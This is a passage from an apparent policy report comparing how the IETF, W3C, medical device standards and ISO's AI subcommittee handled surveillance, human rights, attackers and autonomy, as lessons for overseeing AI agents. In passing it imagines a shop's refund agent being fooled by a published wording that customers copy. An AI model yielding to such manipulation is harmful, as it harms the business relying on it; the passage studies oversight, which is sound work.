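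*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) defines an attack as behaviour that subverts the intent of the communicating parties without their agreement, regardless of motive. The reason given is technical: an intelligence agency, an advertising company and a criminal can all use the same techniques, so a protocol that lets a benevolent watcher in also lets in the others.

If asked, authors had to have a good answer about whether pervasive monitoring was relevant to their work and how they had considered it, but they did not have to add a new section. The document is a Best Current Practice and records the consensus of the whole IETF, so a reviewer who asks the question has the institution's backing.

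### Why the redefinition worked

Participants could agree that a protocol should not leak its users' messages, whether they thought the intelligence agencies' surveillance was lawful or scandalous. A statement that mass surveillance violates human rights would have started an argument that engineers from many countries had no good way to settle.

The redefinition also let the IETF handle monitoring through its existing review process. Its documents already had security sections and people who reviewed them, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approved documents, could hold one up. Farrell and Tschofenig promised to treat monitoring in the same way as other protocol vulnerabilities. Engineers could respond with encryption, which was a mature technology, and many IETF participants worked for companies that could deploy it. Some of those companies had their own motive to do so,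 because the *Washington Post* had reported in October 2013 that US and British agencies were tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres.

Later protocols reveal less. QUIC, a newer way to carry web traffic, encrypts transport information that older protocols left readable. Version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, hides more of the exchange that sets up a connection. The redefinition doesn't fully explain the spread of encryption, because free certificates and browser warnings about unencrypted pages also pushed websites towards it.

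In a later draft on extending the threat model, Farrell counted 39 RFCs that referred to the statement on monitoring and 38 that referred to the optional privacy guidance. These nearly equal counts are a poor measure of the two documents' effect, because a citation is weak evidence that anyone changed a design.

Some security specialists think the change went too far. Lazanski (2023), in *A User-Focused Internet Threat Model*, argued that the IETF had transformed the internet's architecture without much thought for cyber defence. Encryption hides traffic from spies, but also from the tools companies use to detect malware. Lazanski pointed out that malware and ransomware hit the most vulnerable people. Farrell and Tschofenig had foreseen this kind of tension. They wrote that making networks unmanageable would be unacceptable, and left the balance to be worked out as real cases arose.

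One such case shows that when one standards body refuses a request, another can still publish a standard that meets it. While the IETF was designing TLS 1.3, representatives of banks asked it to keep an older method of exchanging keys, which let them decrypt and inspect traffic inside their own data centres. The IETF refused, but in 2018 ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 that allowed such inspection.

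### What the redefinition left out

A drawback of the word "attack" is that it directs attention to outsiders. When a person writes to a company's chatbot, the company is one of the communicating parties. It can keep the conversation for years without anyone on the network subverting anything. One could argue that the customer never intended this, so the definition still applies. But encryption, the usual remedy, does not help, because it protects the message on its way to the company, and the company holds the key.

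Commercial surveillance is therefore only partly covered. Farrell and Tschofenig include legal but "privacy-unfriendly" monitoring by companies, which would apply to an internet provider that records which sites its customers visit, but not to a search engine that keeps its own users' searches. For many people, the data that services collect directly is probably most of what companies know about them. Encryption may even have strengthened those services by preventing rivals on the network from collecting the same data.

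The 2013 privacy guidance had covered this problem by describing recipients as observers who can threaten privacy. It defined the harm more broadly than the 2014 statement, which had more force. Describing the safety problems of AI agents as security risks, as a US inquiry did with misaligned behaviour, may similarly add force while narrowing the definition of harm.

### The refusal to design for wiretapping

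In the late 1990s, as telephone calls began to move onto the internet, IETF participants asked whether the new protocols should include wiretapping features, which US law already required of telephone companies. After a long debate, the Internet Architecture Board and the IETF's steering group answered in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804, 2000) that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when creating and maintaining its standards.

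The policy rests on two practical arguments and takes no moral position on wiretapping. First, interception laws differ between countries, so an international body is the wrong place to build them into a protocol. Second, a wiretapping feature makes a protocol more complex, which tends to make it less secure even when nobody uses the feature.

The refusal protected privacy on security grounds, as the 2014 statement later did. It was also comparatively easy to carry out, because the IETF only had to leave something out. Governments could still require interception in equipment, and vendors could still build it. By contrast, a requirement that a service do something for its users, such as explain a refusal or offer an appeal, depends on the cooperation of the people who run the service.

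### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sought that kind of cooperation. In 2011 it set up a working group on Do Not Track, a setting that lets people tell websites not to follow their browsing from site to site. When the setting is on, the browser adds a short line, "DNT: 1", to each request it sends. If a news page loads adverts from thirty companies, all thirty receive the signal.

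The signal was simple enough that browsers could send it within a few months. The group found it harder to agree on what a company must do when it receives the signal. Privacy advocates wanted limits on what companies collect, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research and accept limits on how they used it. The group never agreed on a definition of tracking that both sides were willing to put into practice.

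Microsoft made agreement less likely in 2012 by announcing that its next browser would have the setting on by default. Advertisers replied that a default does not express a person's choice, and some said they would ignore the setting. The main US advertising alliance left the group in 2013. W3C closed the group in January 2019 and published its specification as a note instead of a standard, because too few companies had adopted it.

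The Do Not Track effort had several advantages that people often ask for when choosing where to set value requirements. Its dedicated group worked in public and included advocates, advertisers and browser makers. It addressed a harm that no threat model of the network would identify, because the trackers were recipients of the data. But it relied on companies to give up income voluntarily, and a browser cannot check what a server does with the data it receives.

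A later signal, Global Privacy Control, suggests that enforcement made much of the difference. It works in nearly the same way, sending sites a one-line request not to sell or share the person's data. California's privacy rules require businesses to honour it, and in 2022 the state's attorney general reached a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly because the company had ignored such signals. The newer signal also has the advantage of a narrower request, which the law defines.

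### Human rights as a questionnaire

Human rights reached the IETF through its sister organisation, the Internet Research Task Force, which publishes research and does not set standards. In 2017, a research group there produced RFC 8280, by Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath, which examines how protocols can affect rights such as free expression and proposes questions for protocol designers. The current version of the questions, *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024), states that it is neither an IETF product nor a standard.

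They describe five ways to review a protocol, which reviewers often combine:

- working through the questionnaire
- reading the draft closely for likely effects on networks or society
- interviewing its authors and other experts
- interviewing the people it affects
- studying what happens once the protocol is in use

Anyone can carry out a review at any stage, but an early review is more likely to change the design. The 2003 security guidelines have nothing like the interviews with affected people, which is understandable because an attack on a channel looks much the same whoever is using it.

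Some of the questions lead to requirements as precise as any in a security standard. One is whether a protocol can carry text in Unicode, the system that covers nearly all the world's scripts. Suppose the refund shop's order record has a customer's name as "Łukasz", but the form that sends data to the agent allows only unaccented letters and changes the name to "Lukasz". The agent finds a mismatch and refuses a valid claim. Requiring both systems to use UTF-8, the usual encoding of Unicode, would prevent this. The requirement protects people from unequal treatment without anyone having to define fairness, and a tester could check it in minutes.

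Other questions have no such answer. For instance, a designer has to consider whether readable parts of a message could let somebody treat some traffic worse than the rest. Grover and ten Oever do not recommend specific practices, because the range of protocols is too wide for general advice on how to balance rights against other design goals. They hope that authors who consider the questions carefully will produce an analysis that others can discuss.

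The guidelines' main weakness is that nobody has to use them. Grover and ten Oever acknowledge that security sections indirectly cover some threats to rights, but they describe privacy reviews, and even more so human rights assessments, as "neither standardized nor implemented". An author can leave every question in the guidelines unanswered and still publish a standard. The rule for security was stricter even in 1993, when authors had to write at least one line about it.

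### What researchers found inside these bodies

Nick Doty, who worked on privacy at W3C, examined how privacy reviews developed at the IETF and W3C in *Reviewing for Privacy in Internet and Web Standard-Setting* (2015), with the older practice of security reviews as a model. Doty's dissertation, *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards* (2020), drew on interviews with participants, mailing-list archives and Doty's own involvement, and covered the Do Not Track dispute. In Doty's account, privacy had become a normal topic of review, but the quality of the work still depended a good deal on which individuals chose to do it.

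Cath did ethnographic fieldwork at the IETF for *Changing Minds and Machines* (2021), attending meetings and interviewing engineers and rights advocates. Anyone may join the IETF, but Cath found its culture much less open than its rules. Newcomers had to cope with abrasive debate and unwritten hierarchies. Many engineers were reluctant to regard their work as political, so advocates spent much of their effort establishing that rights were a proper subject for the IETF.

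In *Wired Norms* (2020), ten Oever combined interviews and observation with computer analysis of mailing lists, and offered a less cultural explanation. Participants' overriding aim is to let independently run networks connect to one another. They accept other values that help with this aim or don't interfere with it, and resist those that do interfere. This fits the record on encryption quite well, because two networks can exchange encrypted traffic as easily as unencrypted traffic.

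All three took part in the processes they studied, and two of them wrote the first human rights guidelines. This gave them access that an outsider would struggle to get, but it also gave them a stake in concluding that rights deserve more attention. None of the studies can show what would have happened if the same advocates had made their case to a different body.

### Can protocols settle social disputes?

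Many engineers reply that protocols are the wrong place to look for a solution, because a protocol is a general tool whose effects depend on what people build with it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, which can transmit a personal home page or somebody's health records. They note that nobody who designs an extension to HTTP can foresee the privacy risks of every use. Farrell and Tschofenig likewise put the legal and political aspects of surveillance outside the IETF's scope and called on the wider internet community to deal with them.

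Internet governance scholars Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei developed the objection in *Requiem for a Dream* (2019). They doubt that designers can reliably build human rights into protocols, since later decisions by companies and governments matter more. Rights also conflict. Anonymity protects both dissidents and blackmailers, and it is not obvious why unelected engineers should decide between them.

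This objection seems right about outcomes. No protocol could determine whether the refund agent's decisions are fair, and Do Not Track shows that a technical signal may not settle a dispute about money. The objection is weaker about what a protocol makes possible. A field for the reason behind a refusal, like a record of a person's approval, is easier to include from the start than to add once a law requires it, and including it does not require deciding which refusals are fair.

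The engineers also apply their own argument inconsistently. Security is a social matter too, because somebody has to decide who is authorised, but the IETF has never considered this a reason to leave security out.

### What the two bodies have begun on AI agents

By October 2026, the IETF had two working groups on closely related problems (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). The AI Preferences group is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content for training or other purposes. The group does not try to enforce these preferences or check whether anyone respects them, so they could be widely ignored, as Do Not Track requests were. Publishers have somewhat better prospects than web users had, because EU copyright law already lets rights holders opt out of some automated copying by machine-readable means.

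The second group, Web Bot Auth, works on cryptographic proof of identity for automated visitors to websites. The charter that the IETF circulated when the group was formed covers authenticating agents, but not the people they act for. It also excludes defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and tracking their reputation.

Work on communication between agents was at an earlier stage. In March, an IETF session surveyed efforts at W3C, the Linux Foundation and elsewhere, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. In July, participants in Vienna considered a new working group called agentproto, whose draft charter appears in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026). The group would write a protocol for sessions between agents, or between agents and tools, and a framework showing how it fits with other standards.

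The draft charter takes some useful first steps towards oversight requirements. An agent would have an identity separate from its user's, so that the household's owner could withdraw the agent's access without losing their own, give it only some of their permissions, and see afterwards which actions were the agent's. The framework would also provide a way to ask for confirmation before an agent performs an operation. A standard message could then be used to enforce a rule that the owner must approve any purchase above €100.

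The group would not standardise how agents behave, decide or plan. The draft also excludes "behavioral security", for example preventing a model from hallucinating, but it allows user confirmation as a way to reduce the damage. The group would not design the screens on which people see the agent's requests. A protocol of this kind could record that a person approved a payment, but not whether they had enough time and information to judge it.

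The draft goes beyond security and identity to mention privacy, personal data and confirmation by the user, but it does not mention fairness, discrimination or effects on third parties. The person who confirms is the one the agent works for, so the protocol would give a role to the refund shop's reviewer but not to the customer who was refused.

The room in Vienna supported the idea but not the details. Draft minutes, which a co-chair compiled with the help of an AI agent, appear in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) and give these non-binding shows of hands:

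| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most of the recorded objections in the vote on scope concerned unclear terms, overlap with existing protocols and a plan that was too large, rather than a lack of attention to values. Nobody in the minutes raised discrimination. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote the statement on surveillance, suggested dropping the framework and waiting until others had shown that agents can pass authorisation information around safely. Altanai Bisht objected to leaving out behavioural security altogether and wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that help applications detect misuse, such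 as fake calls. Naveed Ihsanullah said an audit is only worth building if it can identify who was responsible for an agent, and noted that login credentials expire.

The low number of willing implementers may matter more than the dispute about scope. Only 42 people offered to implement the protocols, less than a third of the number who offered to write or review drafts. Existing agent protocols already have users, and one participant asked why their communities would rebuild on an IETF standard.

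Two other proposals moved forward alongside agentproto. One concerns how agents find each other. At its July session, the area director, who oversees that part of the IETF's work, hoped to have a group ready by November, according to the IETF's notes. One participant wanted to define trust first. The other proposal, on auditing, had its own session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF's agenda included the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, and the need for audits among end users as well as companies. An audit trail that customers could use would help make decisions contestable, depending on who may read it.

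W3C's work has less formal standing so far. Its AI Agent Protocol Community Group, started in 2025, aims to develop protocols for agents to discover, identify and collaborate with one another, a stated mission close to the IETF's. Community groups are open to anyone, and their reports are not W3C standards. Another community group took up WebMCP, a proposal by engineers at Microsoft and Google that lets a website offer functions to an agent in the user's browser. Its designers intended it for a person working alongside the agent and listed fully autonomous use among its non-goals.

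Flanagan found less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. They also handle proposals differently at later stages. Before a W3C specification can become a standard, specialist groups review it for accessibility, internationalisation, privacy and security. The W3C process therefore regularly covers disabled people's access to the web, while the IETF still has no regular step for considering human rights.

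## What happened when medical device safety standards had to deal with attackers?

Internet engineers built security into their procedures early and are still working out what to do about human rights. Medical device engineers, by contrast, had a mature method for preventing accidental harm to patients before they paid much attention to deliberate harm. Their standards did eventually cope with attackers, but a binding US rule took almost fifteen years, which suggests that security bodies aren't the only ones with blind spots.

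### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, without any attacker being involved. Some of the patients died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together the causes from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson later helped develop the hazard analysis method STPA.

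The machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired at X-ray strength while the filter was out of the way, the patient received far too much radiation.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL replaced some of these protections with software. The Therac-20 turned out to contain one of the same software faults, but its locks had kept the fault from hurting anyone.

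At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did, and the same thing happened again. After five attempts, the patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

The operator was at the controls throughout and could have stopped the treatment, so the clinic would have met a simple oversight requirement. But the display was wrong, and operators had become used to interruptions and did not take them seriously. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Some error messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

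AECL was overconfident too. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without giving a reason. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch, though it had never reproduced the fault. It changed how the machine checked the turntable's position and claimed to have cut the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000, but four more overdoses followed.

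Staff at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, eventually found one of the causes. If an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly enough, part of the software missed the change. After some practice, the hospital's physicist could type fast enough to produce the fault at will.

Other hospitals learned about the accidents slowly. AECL told hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990.

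### How the standards turned harm into duties

The standards that followed the Therac-25 address many of the same failures, though it was not the only reason for them. IEC 60601-1-4, from 1996, covered medical equipment with programmable electronics. It required manufacturers to follow a documented development process and to include software among the possible causes of harm, which AECL's analysis had failed to do. IEC later merged these requirements into its main standard for medical electrical equipment.

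ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, first appeared in 2000. *Using Medical Device Standards for Design and Risk Management* describes six stages. The manufacturer analyses the risks, evaluates them, controls them, judges whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable, writes a report, and keeps collecting information once the device is in production and on sale.

The standard ranks the possible controls. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* explains that manufacturers should prefer an inherently safe design to a protective measure, and a protective measure to a warning. For the Therac-25, a mechanical lock would therefore have ranked above a clearer error message. Manufacturers also need objective evidence that each control works. An assessor can trace any hazard in the file to a control and a test result.

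IEC 62304, from 2006, applies to the software itself and sorts it into three classes: software that cannot cause injury, software that could cause a minor injury, and software that could kill or seriously injure someone. The higher the class, the more design and testing the manufacturer must document. A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software, apparently with very little documentation. The standard would not allow so little for a radiation therapy machine.

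Under IEC 62366-1, the 2015 usability standard, manufacturers identify the tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone, then watch representative users carry them out on the finished design. In such a test of the Therac-25, the manufacturer might have shown ten operators a false "no dose" message and counted how many pressed the key to proceed. The standard uses the term "use error" instead of "user error" to avoid assuming that the operator is to blame.

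This is a much better oversight requirement than a rule that an operator must be present, because it tests whether people can detect a failure with the information they have. The shop in the earlier example could test its reviewer the same way, by slipping refusals it knows are wrongful into the day's cases.

### The arithmetic of risk

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) lists two parts of this probability: P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm. The probability of harm is P1 × P2.

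Suppose a hospital pump that delivers drugs into a vein runs too fast in 1 of every 10,000 infusions (P1). Nurses usually notice in time, but 1 in 50 of these cases leads to serious harm (P2). The probability of serious harm per infusion is 1/10,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 500,000. If hospitals use this pump model for two million infusions a year, about four patients suffer serious harm.

The more severe the harm, the lower the probability that is tolerable. The manufacturer might accept a bruise in 1 of 10,000 infusions, but serious harm in no more than 1 in a million. The pump's risk of serious harm is twice that limit. A louder alarm could halve P2 to 1 in 100, which would only just meet the limit. Software that blocks rates above the drug's safe maximum might instead cut P1 to 1 in 100,000. Even without the louder alarm, serious harm would then occur in 1 of 5 million infusions, or to one patient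 every two and a half years.

*Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* notes that ISO 14971 does not define acceptable levels of risk, so the manufacturer sets the limit. The figures for probability and severity are often uncertain. According to *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, the standard lets manufacturers group them into levels, which experts assign, when exact numbers are unavailable.

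P1 is especially hard to estimate for software. Engineers can measure how often a part wears out, but a programming fault is present from the start and causes problems whenever certain conditions occur. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argued that anyone who knew enough about a flaw to calculate its probability could fix it instead. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that software would fail when they assigned it to a class.

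### Why an attacker breaks the arithmetic

An attacker can choose the conditions under which a fault occurs, so a fault's rarity offers no protection once the attacker knows how to trigger it. The Tyler accidents illustrate this, although they involved no malice. Few operators typed fast enough to trigger the fault by chance, but the physicist could trigger it deliberately after learning the sequence.

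Suppose the pump's remaining fault occurs only if somebody changes the drug and the rate within the same second. An attacker who has broken into a hospital's network could send that sequence to all 500 of its pumps at once. P1 for these pumps would then be 1 instead of 1 in 100,000. If P2 stayed at 1 in 50, the attack would seriously harm about ten patients. P2 would probably rise too, because nurses could not deal with 500 faulty pumps at the same time.

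The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers two problems that attackers create. First, a manufacturer might judge a software fault acceptable because clinical staff would rarely come across it, but an attacker could find a way to trigger it continuously. Second, an attacker could harm many patients at once, and FDA asks manufacturers how their devices would withstand such an attack. Its example is a ward's bedside monitors all restarting together, with too few staff to watch every patient.

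FDA concludes that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack from historical data or modelling. It asks manufacturers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can assume the worst case or justify a milder assessment. If a hired tester exploits a weakness, FDA expects attackers to find it easier to exploit over the device's life.

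*A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety* shows how to fit exploitability into the older formula. In its example, someone changes an infusion pump's dosing settings without authorisation. An exploitability rating replaces P1, and a rating of whether people would notice in time replaces P2. A safety analyst then rates the severity on clinical grounds, and this rating overrides the security team's view of how serious the attack is.

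This keeps the focus on patient harm, but the resulting score can no longer forecast how many patients will be harmed. A P1 of 0.01 predicts one hazardous situation in a hundred uses, whereas an exploitability rating of 0.01 doesn't predict how many attacks will occur. The score can still help a manufacturer decide which weakness to fix first.

A simpler method sets the likelihood of every attack to 1. *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (2020) describes a scoring system that does this, based on FDA's advice to assume the worst when data are lacking. This avoids false precision, but if severity alone determines the ranking, a weakness that an unskilled attacker could exploit ranks no higher than an equally severe one that requires a laboratory to exploit.

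The shop's refund agent has the same two kinds of risk. Its rate of wrongful refusals should stay fairly steady while the model and the customers stay the same, but this month's five successful attacks are a poor guide to how many will succeed next month. If someone publishes a wording that fools the agent and 500 people copy it, the shop loses $250,000 instead of $2,500. The shop therefore needs to measure the agent's error rate and separately assess how easy the agent is to fool.

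### Fifteen years from attack to rule

In 2008, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues published *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, which they believed was the first rigorous public study of the security of a commercial implant. The team, which included a practising cardiologist, examined one model of defibrillator, a device under the skin that corrects dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock. Doctors read its data and change its settings by radio, using a machine called a programmer.

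The researchers recorded the radio signals, worked out much of the protocol and built their own transmitter from general-purpose equipment. They could obtain the patient's name and medical history just by listening to the signals. With the transmitter, they could also change or switch off treatments and make the defibrillator deliver a shock. They found evidence that an attacker could drain the device's battery by keeping it communicating.

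The researchers carried out the attacks from no more than several centimetres away and did not try to extend the range. They knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. The finding was still serious because the defibrillator accepted commands from anyone who used the right protocol. The commercial programming devices they examined also had nothing to prevent unauthorised use.

The response came in stages:

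| Date | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | FDA guidance on security in applications to sell a device | Recommendation |
| 2016 | FDA guidance on devices already in use; AAMI TIR57 on security risk management | Recommendation |
| 2021 | IEC 81001-5-1 on security throughout the life of health software | Voluntary standard |
| March 2023 | Section 524B of the US device law takes effect | Law |
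| 2023 | ANSI/AAMI SW96, with requirements for security risk management | Voluntary standard |

The first guidance came more than six years after the study, and the specific law, Section 524B, took almost fifteen. It applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses, supply security updates, and give FDA a list of the software components. These duties apply only to new applications to market a device, so many implants from before 2023 that aren't covered will remain in patients' bodies for years.

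Fifteen years somewhat overstates the gap. FDA already had general powers over unsafe devices, and in 2017 it approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the US. Since May 2021, the EU's medical device regulation has also required manufacturers to consider information security. Rules on accidental harm were slow to arrive too. US requirements for design controls took effect in 1997, ten years after the last Therac-25 overdose.

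The absence of known victims probably explains part of the delay. The safety standards' definitions explain less of it. ISO 14971 defines harm without regard to its cause, so a shock caused by an attacker has counted as harm since the first edition. But the methods covered less than the definition, because they relied on failure rates and on experts who knew about accidents. IEC 62366-1 lists sabotage as an example of "abnormal use", which its usability process does not assess or mitigate.

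The opposite happened with Microsoft's threat modelling memo. Its definition of a threat included accidents, but the analysts who used it came to concentrate on attackers. In both fields, people's training and tools influenced what they looked for at least as much as the wording of their mandate did.

The medical bodies dealt with the problem themselves rather than handing it to a security committee. AAMI, a US association for medical technology, based TIR57 and SW96 on the framework of ISO 14971, and committees for medical equipment and health informatics developed IEC 81001-5-1. But these groups borrowed heavily from security specialists. FDA now recommends threat modelling and suggests that manufacturers assume an attacker who controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop and replay messages. This attacker model is very close to the one the IETF published for internet protocols in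 2003.

The FDA asks manufacturers for two linked assessments, one for safety and one for security. It also wants them to check that a control for one kind of risk does not create another. Assessing the two separately makes sense because the risks only partly overlap. Drawing on EU guidance, *On Medical Device Cybersecurity Compliance in EU* (2021) distinguishes security risks that affect safety, security risks that do not, and safety risks unrelated to security.

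The security guidance is also narrower because it comes from a safety regulator. FDA does not generally consider the loss of confidential health information a direct impact on safety and effectiveness, and leaves its protection to other laws. Six of the nine attack results that Halperin and colleagues tabulated concerned privacy. FDA does ask manufacturers to protect data whose disclosure could lead to patient harm, such as the keys that control a device. But the guidance largely does not cover other disclosures, such as a neighbour learning a patient's diagnosis from the implant's radio signal.

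### The emergency override

A woman with an implanted defibrillator might collapse on holiday while the device is giving her shocks she does not need. The local doctors, who have never seen her before, would need immediate access to the implant. A security control that requires her own clinic's password could kill her, but an implant that accepts commands from any programming device would also accept them from an attacker.

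One response is to disable the device's wireless connection, as Dick Cheney's doctors did with his implant while he was US vice president. But the patient then loses the benefits of the connection, such as monitoring at home.

James, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Security and Safety*, reviewed ways to allow emergency access to implants and found that each moves the risk somewhere else:

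| Way in | What opens it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | A magnet or short-range signal near the patient | Anyone who gets close can use it |
| Emergency credential | A special code, often with a later review | Staff cannot find or remember the code |
| Mediator | A separate device that controls access | The device is missing or faulty |
| Manufacturer | Remote approval from the company | The approval comes too late |
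| Context | Signs of an emergency, such as physical distress | The system misreads the signs |

*Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Fu and Kohno, 2008) proposed a device, worn like a medical bracelet, that controls access to the patient's implant. It blocks strangers while the patient is wearing it. Anyone can open access by taking it off, so doctors don't need a code, but an attacker has to remove the bracelet first. The design "fails open", meaning that losing the bracelet leaves the implant unprotected but still accessible in an emergency.

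A hypothetical calculation shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose doctors new to the patient need access to 5,000 implants a year, a password causes a dangerous delay in 1% of these cases, and one in ten of the delayed patients dies. The password then causes five deaths a year, and is worth having only if it prevents more than five deaths a year from attacks. Attacks may not have killed anyone so far, but past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, so someone has to judge how many deaths the password would prevent.

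The standards require manufacturers to weigh safety risks against security risks and document their reasons, but they do not prescribe one mechanism for resolving the conflict. The FDA prefers cryptographic proof of identity but accepts other grounds for access if a benefit and risk assessment supports them. One example is a programming device that gains extra privileges through a very short-range signal, which a monitor elsewhere in the home could not produce. The FDA also suggests physical actions, such as pressing a switch, to confirm commands that could cause harm.

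James and colleagues consider this kind of approach inadequate. They want regulators to set a maximum delay for emergency access, require a record of every override and test the procedure with people under stress. Their case is plausible, but it rests on a literature review and reasoning from other fields. They did not measure how long doctors take with each mechanism.

Limiting what the emergency route can do reduces the conflict between emergency access and security. A magnet held over a typical implanted defibrillator suspends its shocks but cannot reprogram it, so an attacker with a magnet can do only some of the harm that an attacker with a device programmer could. Leveson similarly recommends that all safety-critical systems make it easy to reach a safe state and hard to reach an unsafe one.

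The household's email agent could follow the same principle by letting anyone in the family pause it but only the owner raise its spending limit. However, stopping is not always safe. Some patients depend on their pacemaker for every heartbeat. An agent that stops after cancelling a train ticket but before buying the new one leaves its owner without a ticket. So a requirement for a stop button should specify the state in which the agent must leave things.

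### Medical devices with some autonomy

Some medical devices already act with little step-by-step direction. An automated insulin system can measure a patient's glucose, calculate a dose and deliver it while the patient sleeps. IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report, gives manufacturers guidance on applying risk management and usability engineering to equipment with a "degree of autonomy", including medical robots.

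The report describes autonomy through four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. A person or the device can perform each function. A simple dose calculator generates an option, and the patient selects it and carries it out. The automated insulin system does all four. This breakdown is more useful for oversight than a label such as "autonomous" because it shows which decisions a person still makes and what information they need. The shop could let its agent monitor requests and suggest answers, but have a person make the selection whenever the agent suggests a refusal.

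ISO (2025) listed a proposal for a successor, a technical specification on medical equipment "employing a level of autonomy", registered on 22 December. The project belongs to a joint group under ISO's robotics committee and has a 36-month timetable. Even if the national bodies approved it promptly, publication is unlikely before the end of 2028. Leveson warned that standards can take perhaps a decade to update, and so advised against naming specific techniques in them.

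### Intended use, approval and the patient

Three features of medical regulation make these methods work, and many AI agents lack all of them. The first is a defined intended use. A manufacturer can list the hazards of an infusion pump because the pump has one purpose, but the maker of a general-purpose agent does not know whether a customer will use it to sort photographs or run payroll. Doshi and colleagues had the same problem when they applied hazard analysis to agents.

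Autonomy makes the boundary harder to maintain. With an ordinary device, a clinician can notice when someone is using it for the wrong purpose. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an autonomous medical device would itself have to enforce the limits on its use in situations that no practitioner can monitor. A narrow agent such as the refund agent could do this fairly well if it had access only to the refund system, but an agent with a web browser and a bank card has no comparable boundary.

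ISO 14971 lets manufacturers set their own limits for acceptable risk, which would be a serious weakness if nobody checked them. For many devices, the FDA reviews the evidence and can keep the product off the market. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption to withstand a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer's further evidence is inadequate, the FDA would probably refuse to clear the software.

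Most AI agents reach their users without any such review. A review would also be difficult because developers may replace the underlying model several times a year. FDA has partly adapted to this problem by letting makers of AI-enabled devices seek advance approval for planned changes, but they have to describe those changes in a plan. Leveson and Turner quoted a physicist's proposal that an independent panel analyse each new type of accelerator before hospitals used it, which resembles current proposals to audit AI developers.

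The third feature is a known patient. Doctors choose an implant for a particular person, who can usually consent, and check on that person afterwards. The patient receives the benefits and bears most of the risks. The refund agent serves the shop, while the risk of a wrongful refusal falls on customers who did not choose the agent and may not know it exists. Clinical evidence helps manufacturers judge how severe an overdose is, but there is no agreed scale for comparing a lost refund with a leaked address or an unfair decision.

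Even when the patient is known, these standards can miss unequal treatment. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate on dark skin. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared hospital patients' oximeter readings that appeared acceptable with blood tests. The tests showed dangerously low oxygen for about 12% of the readings from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. The harm was physical and accidental, so it was covered by ISO 14971, but an average error rate across all patients did not show the difference. In January 2025, the FDA published draft recommendations for more thorough testing across skin tones.

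## What has the dedicated ISO/IEC committee on AI produced?

SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for artificial intelligence, has to cover everything from spam filters to robots, whereas medical device committees could build on long experience with one kind of product. Since its first meeting in 2018, SC 42 has published dozens of documents, some on subjects that a security committee would probably not have covered. However, its best-known standards describe how organisations should manage AI and set few requirements for particular systems. As of June 2026, it had no project with agents in the title.

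### How SC 42 and SC 27 divide the work

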